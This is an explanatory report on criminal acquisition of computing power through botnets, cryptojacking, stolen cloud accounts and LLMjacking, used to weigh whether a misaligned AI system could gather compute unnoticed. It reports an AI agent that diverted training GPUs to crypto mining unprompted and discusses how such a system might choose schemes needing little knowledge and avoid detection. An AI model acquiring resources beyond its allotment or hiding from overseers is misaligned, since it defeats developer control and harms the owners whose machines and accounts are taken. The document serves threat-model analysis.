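# How criminals obtain computing power through botnets, cryptojacking and stolen cloud accounts, and how much they need to know

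## What is stolen computing, and why does it bear on AI risk?

Stolen computing is the use of other people's processors, electricity or cloud accounts without their permission. Criminals have obtained it in three main ways. They infect machines with malware (software that works against the owner of the machine it runs on), mine cryptocurrency on other people's hardware, and rent computers from cloud companies through accounts they stole or opened by fraud. The three overlap a good deal, because criminals often use infected machines and stolen accounts for mining.

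This history bears on AI risk because AI systems need computing power to run. A misaligned system, meaning one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, might have a use for more computing power than its developers gave it, and it would own no hardware. Whether it could get more anyway depends partly on how much it would need to know. Criminals with little hardware of their own have been taking computing power without paying for it for over twenty years, and their experience helps show how much knowledge that requires.

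### Infected machines

A bot is a computer that malware lets someone control remotely, and a botnet is a set of bots that one operator can command as a group. Owners seldom know that their computers are bots. American and European authorities broke up the Sality botnet on 31 August 2026, and the owners of its computers were "typically unaware" that they were part of it, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*.

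A botnet gives its operator many machines with ordinary internet connections. According to Help Net Security's *Global sinkhole operation ends Sality botnet’s 23-year run* (2026), Sality's operator used them over 23 years to send spam, steal passwords, relay other people's traffic and mount DDoS attacks. In a DDoS attack, many machines flood a website or network with traffic until it stops working. ENISA's *Botnet* (2020), a report by the EU's cybersecurity agency, treats DDoS attacks as the typical use of a botnet, and Mirai, a botnet of cameras and home routers, became famous for them in 2016.

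An operator can charge for such services or steal from the machines' owners directly. For its last eight years, Sality mainly delivered a program that replaced the address of a cryptocurrency payment with one of the operator's own. CrowdStrike, a security company that took part in the action against Sality, estimates that this brought in at least $150,000. That minimum averages less than $20,000 a year, not counting whatever the operator earned by other means. Some operators run pay-per-install services, in which they install a customer's program on the bots for a fee.

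To earn anything, the operator has to get orders to the bots. In the simplest design, every bot contacts a command server, which gives the botnet its orders. Such a network is easy to run but also easy to break. In June 2026, Dutch police and the country's National Cyber Security Centre acted against 200 servers that controlled at least 17 million infected devices, or some 85,000 per server (NCSC, 2026). A takedown is an action like this one, in which police or companies cut an operator off from the machines or servers they use.

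A peer-to-peer botnet is harder to take down because its bots pass orders to one another and no single server controls them. Europol, the EU's police agency, says this of the Sality botnet in The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026). Defenders often use sinkholing, which redirects infected machines to contact the defenders instead of the criminals, as Martin explains in *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted* (2026). Sality had no server to redirect the machines from, so CrowdStrike's researchers tampered with each bot's list of peers, adding their own machines to it.

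### Mining as paid guessing

A cryptocurrency is digital money whose users keep a shared public record of payments instead of relying on a bank. In currencies such as Bitcoin and Monero, people compete to add the next batch of payments to the record, and the winner receives new coins. Each competitor guesses a number, attaches it to the batch, and feeds both into a fixed function whose output looks random. The guess wins if the output, written in binary, begins with enough zeros.

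Nobody knows a shortcut, so players can only keep trying numbers, and failed guesses don't improve the next one. If the rules require *k* zeros, each guess wins with probability 1/2^*k*, so a player needs 2^*k* guesses on average. Trail of Bits' *State of the Art Proof-of-Work* (2019) notes that each extra zero doubles the work. Everyone else can check a winning guess with one calculation.

Any processor can do this, since a slow one just makes fewer guesses per second. A lone laptop would almost never win, so miners join pools, which combine their guesses and divide each reward in proportion to what each member contributed. *A First Look at the Crypto-Mining Malware Ecosystem* (Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil, 2019) explains that chips built only for guessing made home computers useless for mining Bitcoin. Some other currencies are designed to resist such chips. Monero, whose payments are also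 hard to trace, switched in late 2019 to a puzzle suited to ordinary processors, according to Alcazarsec's *How Monero’s proof of work works*. Each guess now involves running small random programs, which a general-purpose processor does well and a single-purpose chip does badly. The designers wanted to stop a few large firms from controlling mining, but the change also means that a stolen office computer can earn money.

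Cryptojacking is mining cryptocurrency on machines or accounts without their owners' permission. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil use the word only for scripts in web pages that mine in a visitor's browser, while *A first look at browser-based Cryptojacking* (2018) also records its use for mining malware and rented botnets. This report uses the wider sense. *SoK* (2021), a survey of cryptojacking malware, points out that the operator gets the guesses needed for mining while the victim bears the electricity costs and lost performance. Mining differs from most uses of a stolen machine because the coins go straight to the operator, who needs no customer and does not have to trick or frighten victims into paying.

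### Cloud accounts and access to AI models

A cloud account is an account with a company that rents out computing by the hour and bills the account holder. An intruder may get in with a stolen password or access key, which is a string of characters that lets a program use a cloud account or a paid AI service. Once inside, the intruder can start as many machines as the account's limits allow, including machines with graphics processors, which mine cryptocurrency far faster than ordinary processors. In one case that Microsoft describes, the intruder did all of this within three hours.

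The account holder gets the bill. Microsoft reports attacks that cost the targeted organisations more than $300,000 in fees, and the U.S. Agency for International Development was charged nearly $500,000 after intruders mined on its account, according to SC Media's *USAID subjected to cryptojacking, documents reveal*. Where the operator opened the account by fraud, for instance to use up free trials, the cloud company probably bears the loss. The money again comes from mining. Microsoft adds that mining on rented cloud processors makes no financial sense for anyone who pays the rent, so the victim loses more than the thief gains.

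Since 2024 criminals have had another way to profit from stolen access, called LLMjacking. They use or resell someone else's paid access to a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, and the victim pays for the usage. Morin (2026) writes in *LLMjacking* that taking over AI infrastructure no longer requires any technical skill, because a customer can buy the access ready-made. Morin works for Sysdig, a cloud security company that benefits when the threat looks large. Still, a resale market implies that at least some buyers could not, or did not want to, break in themselves.

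### Would ignorance show?

One line of argument predicts that a misaligned AI system with gaps in its knowledge would fail visibly if it tried to acquire computing in one of these ways. A system may write excellent code and still not know how a particular company reviews its cloud bill, which of the company's servers anyone monitors, or which seller on a criminal forum is a swindler. Little of this is in public text. The system would therefore make mistakes in its first attempts, and people would notice them and be warned while it still controlled very little.

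This argument has several steps, and each can fail. The operation has to depend on facts that the system lacks. Lacking them has to lead the system to make a real mistake, not just waste effort. Somebody has to notice the mistake and recognise that an AI made it. And the mistake has to either stop the system or alarm its developers enough to make them act, before the system succeeds somewhere else.

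People who disagree with this argument reject its first step, and usually its last as well. They argue that generic ways of gaining resources need little local knowledge. A working password opens an account whoever owns it, and a mining program runs much the same on a hospital's server as on a bakery's. An operator who fails with one victim moves on to the next. A system that could identify the gaps in its own knowledge could also choose the activity where they mattered least. If so, an ignorant operator could fail at most schemes and still gain resources through one that required little knowledge.

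Both sides can cite an incident that has already happened. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the training of ROME, an AI agent (a model that runs programs and uses tools on its own), on servers behind Alibaba Cloud's firewall. During training, the agent diverted graphics processors to cryptocurrency mining, although no prompt had asked it to. The developers first noticed a problem through firewall alerts, which they took for a misconfiguration or an outside break-in. They traced the activity to the agent only after the alerts recurred and they compared the times with its logs.

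The agent began mining apparently without needing rare local facts. People noticed the suspicious traffic some time before they realized an AI system was behind it, and they could consult the agent's logs, which the owner of a hijacked machine elsewhere would not have. The case is also weak evidence about how hard it would be to obtain a stranger's processors, because the agent used ones its developers had already assigned to its training.

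The history of these crimes offers a broader test, because many people with very different levels of skill have tried the same few activities. *SoK* mentions scientists arrested for putting cryptocurrency miners on their own institution's servers. At the other end of the skill range, Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil found forums where people with few technical skills could buy what they needed to start a mining campaign. The prediction of visible failure gains support if unskilled people mostly failed early and visibly, and loses some if they did roughly as well as the experts.

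The test is imperfect because court files cover only the criminals who were caught. Measurements of malware also include those who weren't, but they rarely reveal what an operator knew. A criminal also has a lifetime of practical experience that an AI system may lack, or may have only from reading.

### Two measures

To use the history as evidence, we need to establish what the operator of each scheme needed to know and what they lost when something went wrong. This reference classifies both using its own categories rather than an established taxonomy. It divides knowledge into four kinds.

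- *General skill* is programming and system administration that people can learn from public material. It goes some way by itself: Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil describe successful campaigns that ran on standard mining programs and very little infrastructure.
- *Target knowledge* consists of facts about a particular victim, device or provider that the operation depends on, such as how many machines a given account may rent.
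- *Market knowledge* is knowing what criminal sellers offer, what it is worth and whom to trust.
- *Concealment knowledge* is knowing what would let investigators find the operation or identify the operator.

Some facts could count as either target knowledge or concealment knowledge. Microsoft observed that intruders tended to rent machines in ways that didn't fit the customer's habits, as when a user who had never rented a machine suddenly started many. Those habits are a fact about the target, but knowing them could also help an intruder avoid detection. Such a fact counts as target knowledge if the operation cannot work without it, and as concealment knowledge if the operation would still work but be discovered sooner.

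A model trained on public text is likely to have plenty of general skill, but it is more likely to lack facts about targets, markets and concealment. The prediction of visible failure therefore needs support from cases in which operators failed because they lacked those facts.

The second scheme ranks losses: one attempt, one machine or account, the whole operation, and the operator's liberty. The operator loses an attempt when a stolen password no longer works, and a machine when an owner wipes an infected computer. An operator can lose a great many machines without losing the operation. Sality gave its operator access to as many as a million machines at its peak, and defenders cut off a little over 15,000 in August 2026. By then the operator had lost about 98 percent of the machines, many of them no doubt old computers that people threw away, and still had a botnet. The takedown ended the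 operation, but the Justice Department announced only the seizure of internet domains and no arrest.

People can be detained even for using a botnet that someone else runs. ITPro's *Seized database helps Europol snare botnet customers in ‘Operation Endgame’ follow-up sting* reports that customers of SmokeLoader, a pay-per-install botnet, were taken into custody after Europol identified them from a seized database.

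An invented example shows why the levels should be kept apart. A student buys a list of 500 stolen cloud passwords and knows nothing about the firms they belong to. Of these, 490 do not work. He mines on the other ten accounts, and within a week the owners of eight notice and shut the mining down. Despite 498 failures, two accounts are still earning him money. But he paid for the list from a bank account in his own name, and some months later the police seize the seller's records and come to his door. He could make money while knowing almost nothing about his targets, but a single gap in his knowledge of concealment was enough to lead the police to him.

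If each of the 500 passwords has a 2 percent chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.98^500, or more than 99.99 percent. If instead every week carries a 2 percent risk of a mistake that ends the operation, the chance of lasting a year is 0.98^52, or about 35 percent. Repetition therefore helps an operator who can fail and try again, but hurts one who can be stopped by a single mistake. Real attempts are not fully independent, though. A provider that sees hundreds of failed logins may start blocking the rest, so early failures can make later attempts less likely to work.

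## How much computing did criminals obtain, and what could it do?

The quoted size of a botnet is often a count of internet addresses, which can differ from the number of infected computers. Many internet providers lend each customer an address from a shared pool, so a home computer that reconnects may get a new address and be counted twice. Counting addresses can also miss infected computers, because office computers usually share one address and look like a single machine.

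### Addresses and machines

In *Your Botnet is My Botnet*, Stone-Gross, Cova and colleagues (2009) measured both errors on Torpig, a botnet that stole bank and card details. Torpig's bots used the date to calculate the domain names where they would look for their command server, and the criminals had not registered all the names for the coming weeks. The researchers registered some of the unregistered names and received the bots' reports for ten days. Each report included an identifier that the malware derived from the computer's hard disk, so the researchers could recognise most machines even after their IP addresses changed.

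In those ten days, 182,800 infected machines contacted their server from 1,247,642 addresses, an average of 6.8 addresses each. One machine changed its address 694 times. Counting addresses would therefore have overstated the number of machines, and by more in some countries than in others. German machines averaged 13 addresses each and American ones about three, so a count of addresses would have put Italy and Germany at the top, although the United States had the most infected machines. Machines that shared an address would have been undercounted. In one group, 9,336 bots used 2,753 addresses.

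Counting addresses over a shorter period gives a much closer estimate of the number of machines. Torpig's bots reported every twenty minutes, more often than most providers changed their customers' addresses, and within an hour the number of addresses differed from the number of machines by only about 1.3 percent.

Even a correct count of infected machines overstates the computing available at any moment. Stone-Gross and colleagues distinguish a botnet's footprint, all the machines infected over some period, from its live population, the machines in contact with the command server at the same time. Torpig's live population averaged about 48,500, or 27 percent of its ten-day footprint. Many of the other machines were switched off, and some became infected only during the ten days.

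Investigators have linked more than 11 million addresses to the Sality botnet, according to The Brussels Times, but the botnet had about one million machines at its peak. The addresses accumulated over 23 years, so the ratio between the two figures is a poor measure of how often addresses changed. Treating the address count as the botnet's size would overstate it by a factor of at least eleven.

### From coins to computers

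Mining leaves a better record. Mining pools pay according to how many guesses the machines make, so the payments show how much work the machines did, however many addresses they used. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil traced payments to the wallets (the accounts that receive coins) named in mining malware. They estimate that by April 2019 criminals had mined about 741,000 Monero coins, or 4.37 percent of all Monero in circulation. We can convert that share into a number of PCs if we know how many guesses per second all Monero miners made together and how many one PC could make.

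Monero adjusts the difficulty of its puzzle so that somebody wins about every two minutes. *Digging into Browser-based Crypto Mining* (Rüth, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2018) reports that a win took 55.4 billion guesses on average over four weeks that covered most of May 2018. Dividing that by 120 seconds gives about 462 million guesses per second for all miners together. The researchers assume that a single computer mining in a web browser makes 20 to 100 guesses per second. Their own 2013 laptop made 20.

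Mining malware usually runs outside the browser, where the same processor works faster. When the researchers ran optimised code on a powerful server, it made 61.5 million guesses in a little under two days, or roughly 360 per second. An ordinary PC probably fell between the laptop and the server, and 100 guesses per second is a reasonable middle value.

| Input | Value used | Source | Uncertainty |
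|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals' share of Monero | 4.37% | Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil | An average for 2014 to April 2019, not a figure for May 2018 |
| Guesses per second, all miners | 462 million | Rüth and colleagues | Small for May 2018, but the rate was very different in other years |
| Guesses per second, one PC | 100 | Chosen from the measurements by Rüth and colleagues | 20 to 360 |

The criminals' share comes to 0.0437 × 462 million, or about 20.2 million guesses per second. That is the output of 202,000 PCs mining day and night at 100 guesses per second each. It would take about one million PCs at the laptop's rate, or about 56,000 servers at the server's rate. If owners switched their PCs off as often as Torpig's victims did, criminals would have had to infect about 760,000 to match the output of 202,000 running constantly.

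A banned wallet provides a rough check on the PC's guessing rate. A mining pool told Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil that the wallet had earned 1,283.7 coins from 8,099 addresses. At May 2018 rates, a coin took about 11 billion guesses, so each address had contributed an average of about 1.7 billion. A PC making 100 guesses per second would need about 200 days of nonstop work for that, which is plausible because the campaign started in June 2016 and the pool banned the wallet in October 2018. At 20 per second, the PC would need about 1,000 days, longer than the campaign had been running. This makes the figure of one million PCs look too high, but it isn't conclusive, because addresses track machines only loosely, as Torpig showed, and coins took fewer guesses in earlier years.

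The share could be too high or too low. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil could not see payments from one popular pool that keeps them private, and they left out browser mining, so the true average was probably higher. But Monero changed its puzzle in April 2018, and about 72 percent of the campaigns stopped around then because nobody updated their software. Criminals may therefore have had less than their average share in the month the calculation uses. These inputs don't allow an estimate much more precise than 50,000 to one million PCs.

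Renting the same processor time would have cost roughly $1.5 million a month for every cent that a provider charged per PC-hour, since 202,000 PCs supply about 145 million hours of work in a 30-day month. Rent would normally exceed the value of the coins mined because, as Microsoft pointed out, mining on rented cloud processors loses money. That value can be estimated from Coinhive, a service that let websites mine in their visitors' browsers. It produced 1.18 percent of Monero's blocks, which Rüth and colleagues valued at about $150,000 a month. At the same prices, a 4.37 percent share was worth around $560,000 a month.

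This computing power was split among 2,235 campaigns. The largest earned 22 percent of the coins, which corresponds to about 45,000 of the 202,000 PCs. Most were far smaller, and 2,013 of them earned fewer than 100 coins each. At May 2018 rates, 350 PCs would have earned 100 coins in a year.

### Which work suits hijacked machines?

These figures do not measure AI computing. Monero's puzzle at that time relied heavily on memory, and there is no fixed rate for converting its guesses into the multiplications that a neural network performs. Mining also needs unusually little communication between machines, because no guess depends on another, and when an owner switches off a PC, the operator loses only that PC's guesses.

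Password guessing is similar. Someone who has stolen a file of scrambled passwords can scramble one guess after another and look for a match. A thousand machines can each take a thousandth of the guesses. For work like this, the number of machines multiplied by their speed is a fair measure of the operator's computing power.

Computing power is a poor measure of how useful many infected devices are to criminals. Internet cameras, home routers and TV boxes have small processors and little memory, so even a million of them together would make a weak supercomputer. But criminals can use their million separate internet connections for DDoS attacks and for relaying traffic so that it appears to come from ordinary households, neither of which takes much calculation.

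Large language models need memory first of all. Such a model consists mainly of parameters, the numbers that training has adjusted, and the computer must hold them somewhere it can read them quickly. At the common size of two bytes per parameter, a model with 8.6 billion parameters takes up about 17 gigabytes. For each token (a word or piece of a word) that a standard model writes for a single user, the processor reads through all the parameters once, so

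tokens per second ≤ memory speed ÷ size of the model.

A PC whose main memory delivers 50 gigabytes per second could generate at most about three tokens per second with this model. A good graphics card, with memory about 20 times faster, could reach about 60. Developers can shrink a model to half a byte per parameter, usually with some loss of quality. That would reduce this model to about 4.3 gigabytes and let it run on much cheaper hardware.

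Botnets are well suited to running AI models small enough to fit on one machine. Each machine can run its own copy and needs a connection only to receive questions and return answers, so the work divides almost as easily as cryptocurrency mining. An AI system of that size could in principle run many copies on hijacked gaming PCs.

Larger models have to be split. Llama 3 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, takes up 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. That would fill 34 graphics cards with 24 gigabytes of memory each, or nine after the shrinking just described. Over slow links, each machine usually gets some consecutive layers, and every token has to pass through all the machines in turn. With seven machines and a delay of 40 milliseconds per hop, a token takes at least 0.28 seconds, so a single conversation can't go faster than about 3.6 tokens per second, however fast the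 cards are. The machines can serve many conversations at once, which raises their total output. But if one goes offline, the rest have to wait for a replacement that holds the same layers.

### Training over ordinary internet connections

Training is harder because the machines' copies of the parameters must be kept the same. Normally, each machine processes its own share of the text, calculates corrections to the parameters and exchanges them with the others before any machine starts the next step. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one exchange for a model with billions of parameters would take tens of minutes over a home connection, whereas a data centre finishes a whole step in under a second.

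Slow connections also hamper training on long texts. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (2026) tested a standard method in which several graphics processors share each text. The method ran more than 20 times slower over links of 300 megabits per second than over a data-centre network of 100 gigabits per second. Finishing the experiment on the slow links would have taken more than 150 days, so the researchers stopped after measuring the speed.

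Much of the recent research is on sending less data between machines. *Subspace Networks* (2025) reports a way to compress the data sent between machines that hold different layers of a model. With this compression, an 8-billion-parameter model split across four regions with links as slow as 60 megabits per second trained about as well as it did within a single region. The experiment used 64 data-centre graphics cards, so it doesn't show whether the method would work on weak machines.

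Avraham and colleagues at Pluralis Research tackled both problems at once. They trained Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, between 14 May and 23 June 2026 on machines that mostly belonged to outside contributors. They split the model into seven stages and compressed the traffic between stages about a hundredfold. Every 20 steps, machines holding copies of the same stage shared only 5 percent of their parameters, in the background so that no machine had to wait. The system also rerouted work around machines that had failed. Over the 40 days, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, but the run kept up its speed apart from two short drops. It processed 63 percent as much text per unit of rated computing power as an ordinary cluster.

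This removes one of the stronger reasons to think hijacked machines could never train a language model. Bots also come and go without warning, which the software can now handle. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a larger open run, in which anyone could help train a 72-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet links, and reports results comparable to some models trained on conventional clusters.

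The contributors' computers, though, were much more powerful than the average infected PC. Pluralis-8B required each machine to have at least 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, 80 gigabytes of main memory and a download speed of 200 megabits per second. The median machine had 504 gigabytes of main memory, which suggests that many contributors used servers, perhaps rented ones. Only 55 percent of the machines had gaming cards, and by the end a data-centre card was the most common model. Pluralis also ran the first and last stages entirely on its own machines, and a central service checked every newcomer's hardware, software and identity.

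That service also rejected machines that the other machines could not reach. *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge* (2026) lists firewalls and shared addresses among the main obstacles to training across institutions, along with slow networks and incompatible software. Botnets would face the same difficulty. About 79 percent of Torpig's machines were behind a shared address, a firewall or something similar. This did not matter to Torpig because its bots only had to contact a server, not each other.

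A large botnet might still contain enough suitable machines for a run of this size. Pluralis-8B used about 105 machines with graphics cards at any one time, about 61 from contributors and 44 from the project itself. An operator with the 202,000 PCs from the mining example would have that many if one PC in 1,900 met the requirements. None of the studies cited here measured how many infected PCs meet them, and few household PCs have the required 80 gigabytes of main memory.

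A current AI data centre has far more computing capacity than the 40-day run used. The run's speed and efficiency imply that its graphics cards had a combined rated capacity of about 40 H100s, a Nvidia data-centre chip that analysts use as a unit. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* projected that Colossus 2, a data centre in Tennessee, would have the capacity of 1.4 million H100s in 2026, about 35,000 times as much. If it has reached that figure, it could perform all the run's calculations in under half a minute at its rated peak, although no real training job uses a data centre so fully. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* described Colossus 2 in November 2026 as the largest in the world by computing capacity. It ranks second by electrical power, with about 946 megawatts against 1,037 for New Carlisle, a site that Amazon runs for Anthropic, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI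 data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026).

Matching Colossus 2 would take about 3.6 million machines like those in the Pluralis run, or more than five million after allowing for their lower efficiency. Sality had at most one million machines at its peak, most of them presumably ordinary PCs. A botnet would also have to keep growing to match the largest site, because the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI.

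Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* finds that decentralized training is growing about twentyfold a year and is technically feasible even for the most advanced models, but concludes that the groups doing it are unlikely to gather enough computing for such models this decade. That forecast concerns developers who need willing contributors. A thief wouldn't need consent, but would have to find millions of computers with powerful graphics cards and keep those cards and their internet connections busy for weeks without the owners stopping it.

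## How much did the builders of large botnets know?

A thief who wanted millions of computers would probably have to build a botnet. The people who have built large ones range in skill from a Spanish gang that bought its software and reportedly couldn't program to a group that found a way into household devices that firewalls had protected.

### Mariposa

Three Spaniards launched Mariposa, a botnet of Windows PCs, in December 2008. They were 25, 30 and 31 when Spanish police arrested them in February 2010, according to The Register's *How FBI, police busted massive botnet* (2010). They stole passwords and card details from the infected machines, rented out parts of the botnet and charged to install other people's software.

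The gang bought its bot program, Butterfly Bot, from Matjaž Škorjanc, a former computer science student in Slovenia, rather than writing its own. He charged between $500 and $2,000 for the program, according to KrebsOnSecurity, a news site run by the journalist Brian Krebs. He worked closely with the gang's leader, known as Netkairo, to adapt it to the gang's needs, according to Malicious Life, a podcast that interviewed one of the investigators. A Slovenian court later sentenced Škorjanc to almost five years in prison, according to SI-CERT's *Author of Mariposa Bot Sentenced to Almost Five Years in Prison*.

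Other criminals supplied much of the rest. According to Panda Security, a Spanish antivirus company that helped with the investigation, police found evidence on Netkairo's hard disks of suppliers who hacked servers for use as command servers, hid bots from antivirus programs and provided anonymous internet connections. The gang apparently spread some of the bots itself. A hacker who knew of Netkairo's activities told KrebsOnSecurity (2010) that the gang gained control of many machines by putting infected copies of pirated software on file-sharing networks.

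Investigators did not consider the gang highly skilled. Pedro Bustamante of Panda said the operators "did not have advanced hacking skills", and a police spokesman quoted in Virus Bulletin's *Botnet taken down as ringleaders are arrested* (2010) said they were not brilliant programmers. In March 2010, before prosecutors had charged them, two of the operators went to Panda's office in Bilbao and asked for jobs. Luis Corrons, who had worked on the case for Panda, says they told him they hadn't written the bot and had relatively few technical skills. Job applicants usually have reason to exaggerate their abilities, so this admission is fairly believable. Panda's opinion calls for more caution, since a company that sells protection benefits from the idea that anybody can run a botnet. Bustamante also granted that the gang was fairly smart in some of its methods, according to Dark Reading's *Another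 Botnet Gets Dismantled, But This Time With Arrests*.

It is easy to overestimate an operator's skill when the botnet is the only evidence. Correll, another Panda researcher, says in Infosecurity Magazine's *CSI 2010* (2010) that before he and his colleagues met the operators, they had assumed the men were experienced because of how they ran the network, and that they learned otherwise from the men's CVs.

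The gang probably earned less than it could have because it lacked skill. It made about 3,000 euros a month renting out the botnet but never used a tool that would have made online shops pay it commission on its victims' purchases. Correll says investigators found the tool unused on Netkairo's disk, while Malicious Life reports that the gang turned it down when Škorjanc offered it. Both accounts suggest the gang didn't understand what the tool was for.

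Estimates of Mariposa's size differ by more than a factor of ten. Investigators counted about 12.7 million internet addresses. Netkairo told KrebsOnSecurity that the botnet had about 100,000 machines, with a peak of between 500,000 and 900,000. Corrons replied that Panda had only ever claimed to count addresses. SonicWall's *New botnet alert* (2009) repeated an estimate of 200,000 infected machines in early October 2009, with 7,000 more each day. At that rate the gang would have had about 750,000 by 23 December if it lost none. Torpig was measured at 6.8 addresses per machine, and at that ratio Mariposa's 12.7 million addresses would correspond to about 1.9 million machines. Around one million machines seems a reasonable estimate. That would make Mariposa about as large at its peak as Sality, which was written by much more skilled programmers.

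Defence Intelligence, a small Canadian security firm, discovered the botnet about five months after its launch. Its head, Chris Davis, had asked acquaintances at domain-name companies which names received the most requests. He noticed one that received requests at regular intervals, a pattern that people rarely produce but machines do. On 23 December 2009 Defence Intelligence, Panda and their partners took over the domain names that the bots used to reach their command servers.

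The gang lost the whole operation that day but had much of it back within weeks. Davis told KrebsOnSecurity (2010) that Netkairo bribed an employee of the company where the gang registered its domain names and regained control of more than a million PCs. Malicious Life puts the bribe at 500 euros. In January Netkairo used the machines to flood Defence Intelligence's website with traffic, and the attack also disrupted a university and several government agencies that shared its internet provider. The investigators then shut him out for good. To regain the PCs, Netkairo had to know which company to approach and find an employee there who would take a bribe, but he didn't have to do any programming.

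Netkairo exposed himself while trying to regain control of the botnet. The gang normally reached its servers through a VPN, which hides the user's internet address, but this time he connected directly from home. He knew the risk, which was why he had been using the VPN, but he lapsed under pressure.

Other mistakes look more like ignorance. Netkairo kept unencrypted records of his accomplices and money transfers, and he paid for one piece of software through Western Union in his own name. The gang also reused a few nicknames. Buying Butterfly Bot was also a risk, because the program contained licences with the buyers' nicknames, tied to the seller's records, as Corrons explains in The Christian Science Monitor's *How the FBI and Interpol trapped the world's biggest Butterfly botnet*. A buyer who couldn't read the code would have struggled to discover this.

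But Netkairo may not have cared much about hiding. Running a botnet was not a crime in Spain in 2010, and a police captain said it would be almost impossible to send the men to prison. Correll doubted that Netkairo ever expected to be caught. Outsiders can't easily tell whether such a person doesn't know how to hide or sees no need to.

### Mirai

Paras Jha, Josiah White and Dalton Norman wrote their own malware, Mirai, and used it in the summer and autumn of 2016 to build a botnet out of internet cameras, home routers and video recorders. They were 20 and 21 when they pleaded guilty in December 2017, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Charges and Guilty Pleas in Three Computer Crime Cases*.

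Mirai got into many devices using factory passwords that the owners had never changed. The same password works on every device of a given model until the owner changes it, so Mirai's builders needed to know about the products but not about their owners. The weaknesses also tended to last because many such devices, as Computerworld notes, have no built-in way to receive security updates remotely.

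Devices infected with Mirai searched for others to infect, so the botnet grew quickly at first. It took over nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours, doubling in size about every 76 minutes. At that rate, a single infected device would become about 57,000 in 20 hours. Its builders therefore did not need many machines to start with, and most of the growth required no further work from them. The botnet later settled at between 200,000 and 300,000 devices.

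An FBI agent told Wired in December 2017 that the three were very clever but "didn't do anything high level" and simply had a good idea. Elliott Peterson, an FBI agent on the case, also told Wired that others had struggled to build a botnet of more than 100,000 machines. The three passed that number by combining several ways of breaking into devices and making them work on several kinds of processor. The two remarks can both be true if a competent programmer could have built each part of Mirai and the difficulty lay in choosing the parts and making them work together. Norman also helped the others find previously unreported weaknesses in devices, which is harder to describe as ordinary programming.

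The three knew a good deal about DDoS attacks before they built Mirai. Jha and White had founded a company, Protraf Solutions, that sold protection against such attacks, as KrebsOnSecurity (2017) reports. They attacked organisations, then either demanded money to stop or offered them the company's services. Jha had also been attacking the network of his university, Rutgers, since November 2014, nearly two years before Mirai. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2017), Mirai followed a line of earlier work.

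Mirai's creators also knew the market for Minecraft servers. People who run servers for the video game charge players for access, and investigators learned that some were making $100,000 a month at the height of summer. The Wired article quoted in Super Punch's *How a Dorm Room Minecraft Scam Brought Down the Internet* (2017) explains that some operators had rivals' servers attacked so that frustrated players would switch. Mirai's creators built it to gain an advantage in this business and, according to PBS, hoped to win either players for their own server or customers for Jha's protection service.

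At the end of September 2016, days after Mirai had forced Krebs's site offline with traffic from more than 175,000 devices, Jha posted its source code on a criminal forum. Nobody took the botnet down, but its creators stopped being involved with the original version that autumn. By December they had started another botnet, which infected more than 100,000 devices, mostly in the United States. They used it mainly for click fraud, in which hijacked devices generate clicks on advertisements that appear to come from real people. This brought in about 200 bitcoin, worth over $180,000 in January 2017.

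Krebs began looking for the people who wrote the code soon after it appeared. He searched criminal forums and interviewed people who knew them, and in January 2017 he named Jha and White. Several of Jha's associates had told Krebs that they suspected Jha of the attacks on Rutgers, where the attacker had taunted the university online and urged it to buy DDoS protection. The code's writers had drawn Krebs's attention largely by deliberately attacking him, a journalist who specialises in identifying cybercriminals, rather than through technical ignorance.

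### The copies of Mirai

Within days of the code's release, several Mirai botnets were competing for the same devices, and dozens of copies followed. One or more of them attacked Dyn, an internet infrastructure company, on 21 October 2016, making Twitter, Netflix and many other sites hard to reach for much of the day. People who downloaded the code did not have to work out which devices were vulnerable or how to make one program run on many kinds of hardware.

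Daniel Kaye, a British hacker, ran one of the most disruptive copies of Mirai. A German court gave him a suspended sentence for attacks that failed but still cut off internet service for almost a million Deutsche Telekom customers. Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet* attributes the outage to a version of Mirai with an added way to break into routers. Kaye started from the published code, but was therefore running a modified version of it. In July 2017 Krebs publicly linked him to the attacks after following clues Kaye had left online.

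The Deutsche Telekom outage resembles the visible failure we would expect from the argument about ignorant AI systems. Attackers tried something on many devices, it didn't work as intended, and a million households noticed. But the operator already had a working botnet, and the attempt did not immediately lead investigators to him.

Whatever their skill, people who copied Mirai also had to compete for vulnerable devices, and the code gave none of them an advantage over the others because anyone could download it. The original Mirai had about 300,000 devices at its height. If 30 equally successful copies had divided those among themselves, each would have had 10,000, although the supply of vulnerable devices wasn't fixed at 300,000.

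### Aisuru and Kimwolf

The Aisuru botnet appeared in late 2024 and by mid-2025 was carrying out the largest DDoS attacks then on record. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2026), its operators used it in October 2025 to start Kimwolf, a variant that also infected devices on private home networks, where the router normally blocks connections from outside. Earlier botnets of this kind had mostly infected devices that anyone could reach from the internet.

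Kimwolf spread through residential proxy services, which let customers send their internet traffic through ordinary households. Its operators exploited a little-known weakness in these services to reach other devices in the same homes, such as TV boxes and digital photo frames. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2026), this gave them more than two million devices, most of them unofficial Android TV boxes, but the Justice Department's statement, reprinted in Alaska Native News' *Canadian man arrested by international authorities, charged with administrating KimWolf DDoS botnet* (2026), puts the number at over a million. It also links Kimwolf to attacks of nearly 30 terabits per second, about 27 times the 1.1 that PBS reports for Mirai.

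Benjamin Brundage, founder of the small security company Synthient, worked out how Kimwolf was spreading and warned the proxy companies. Most of the affected companies had fixed the weakness by the time he made it public on 2 January 2026, and Kimwolf's growth slowed sharply. Several other botnets then copied Kimwolf's methods, apparently including JackSkid, which also looked for devices on private networks.

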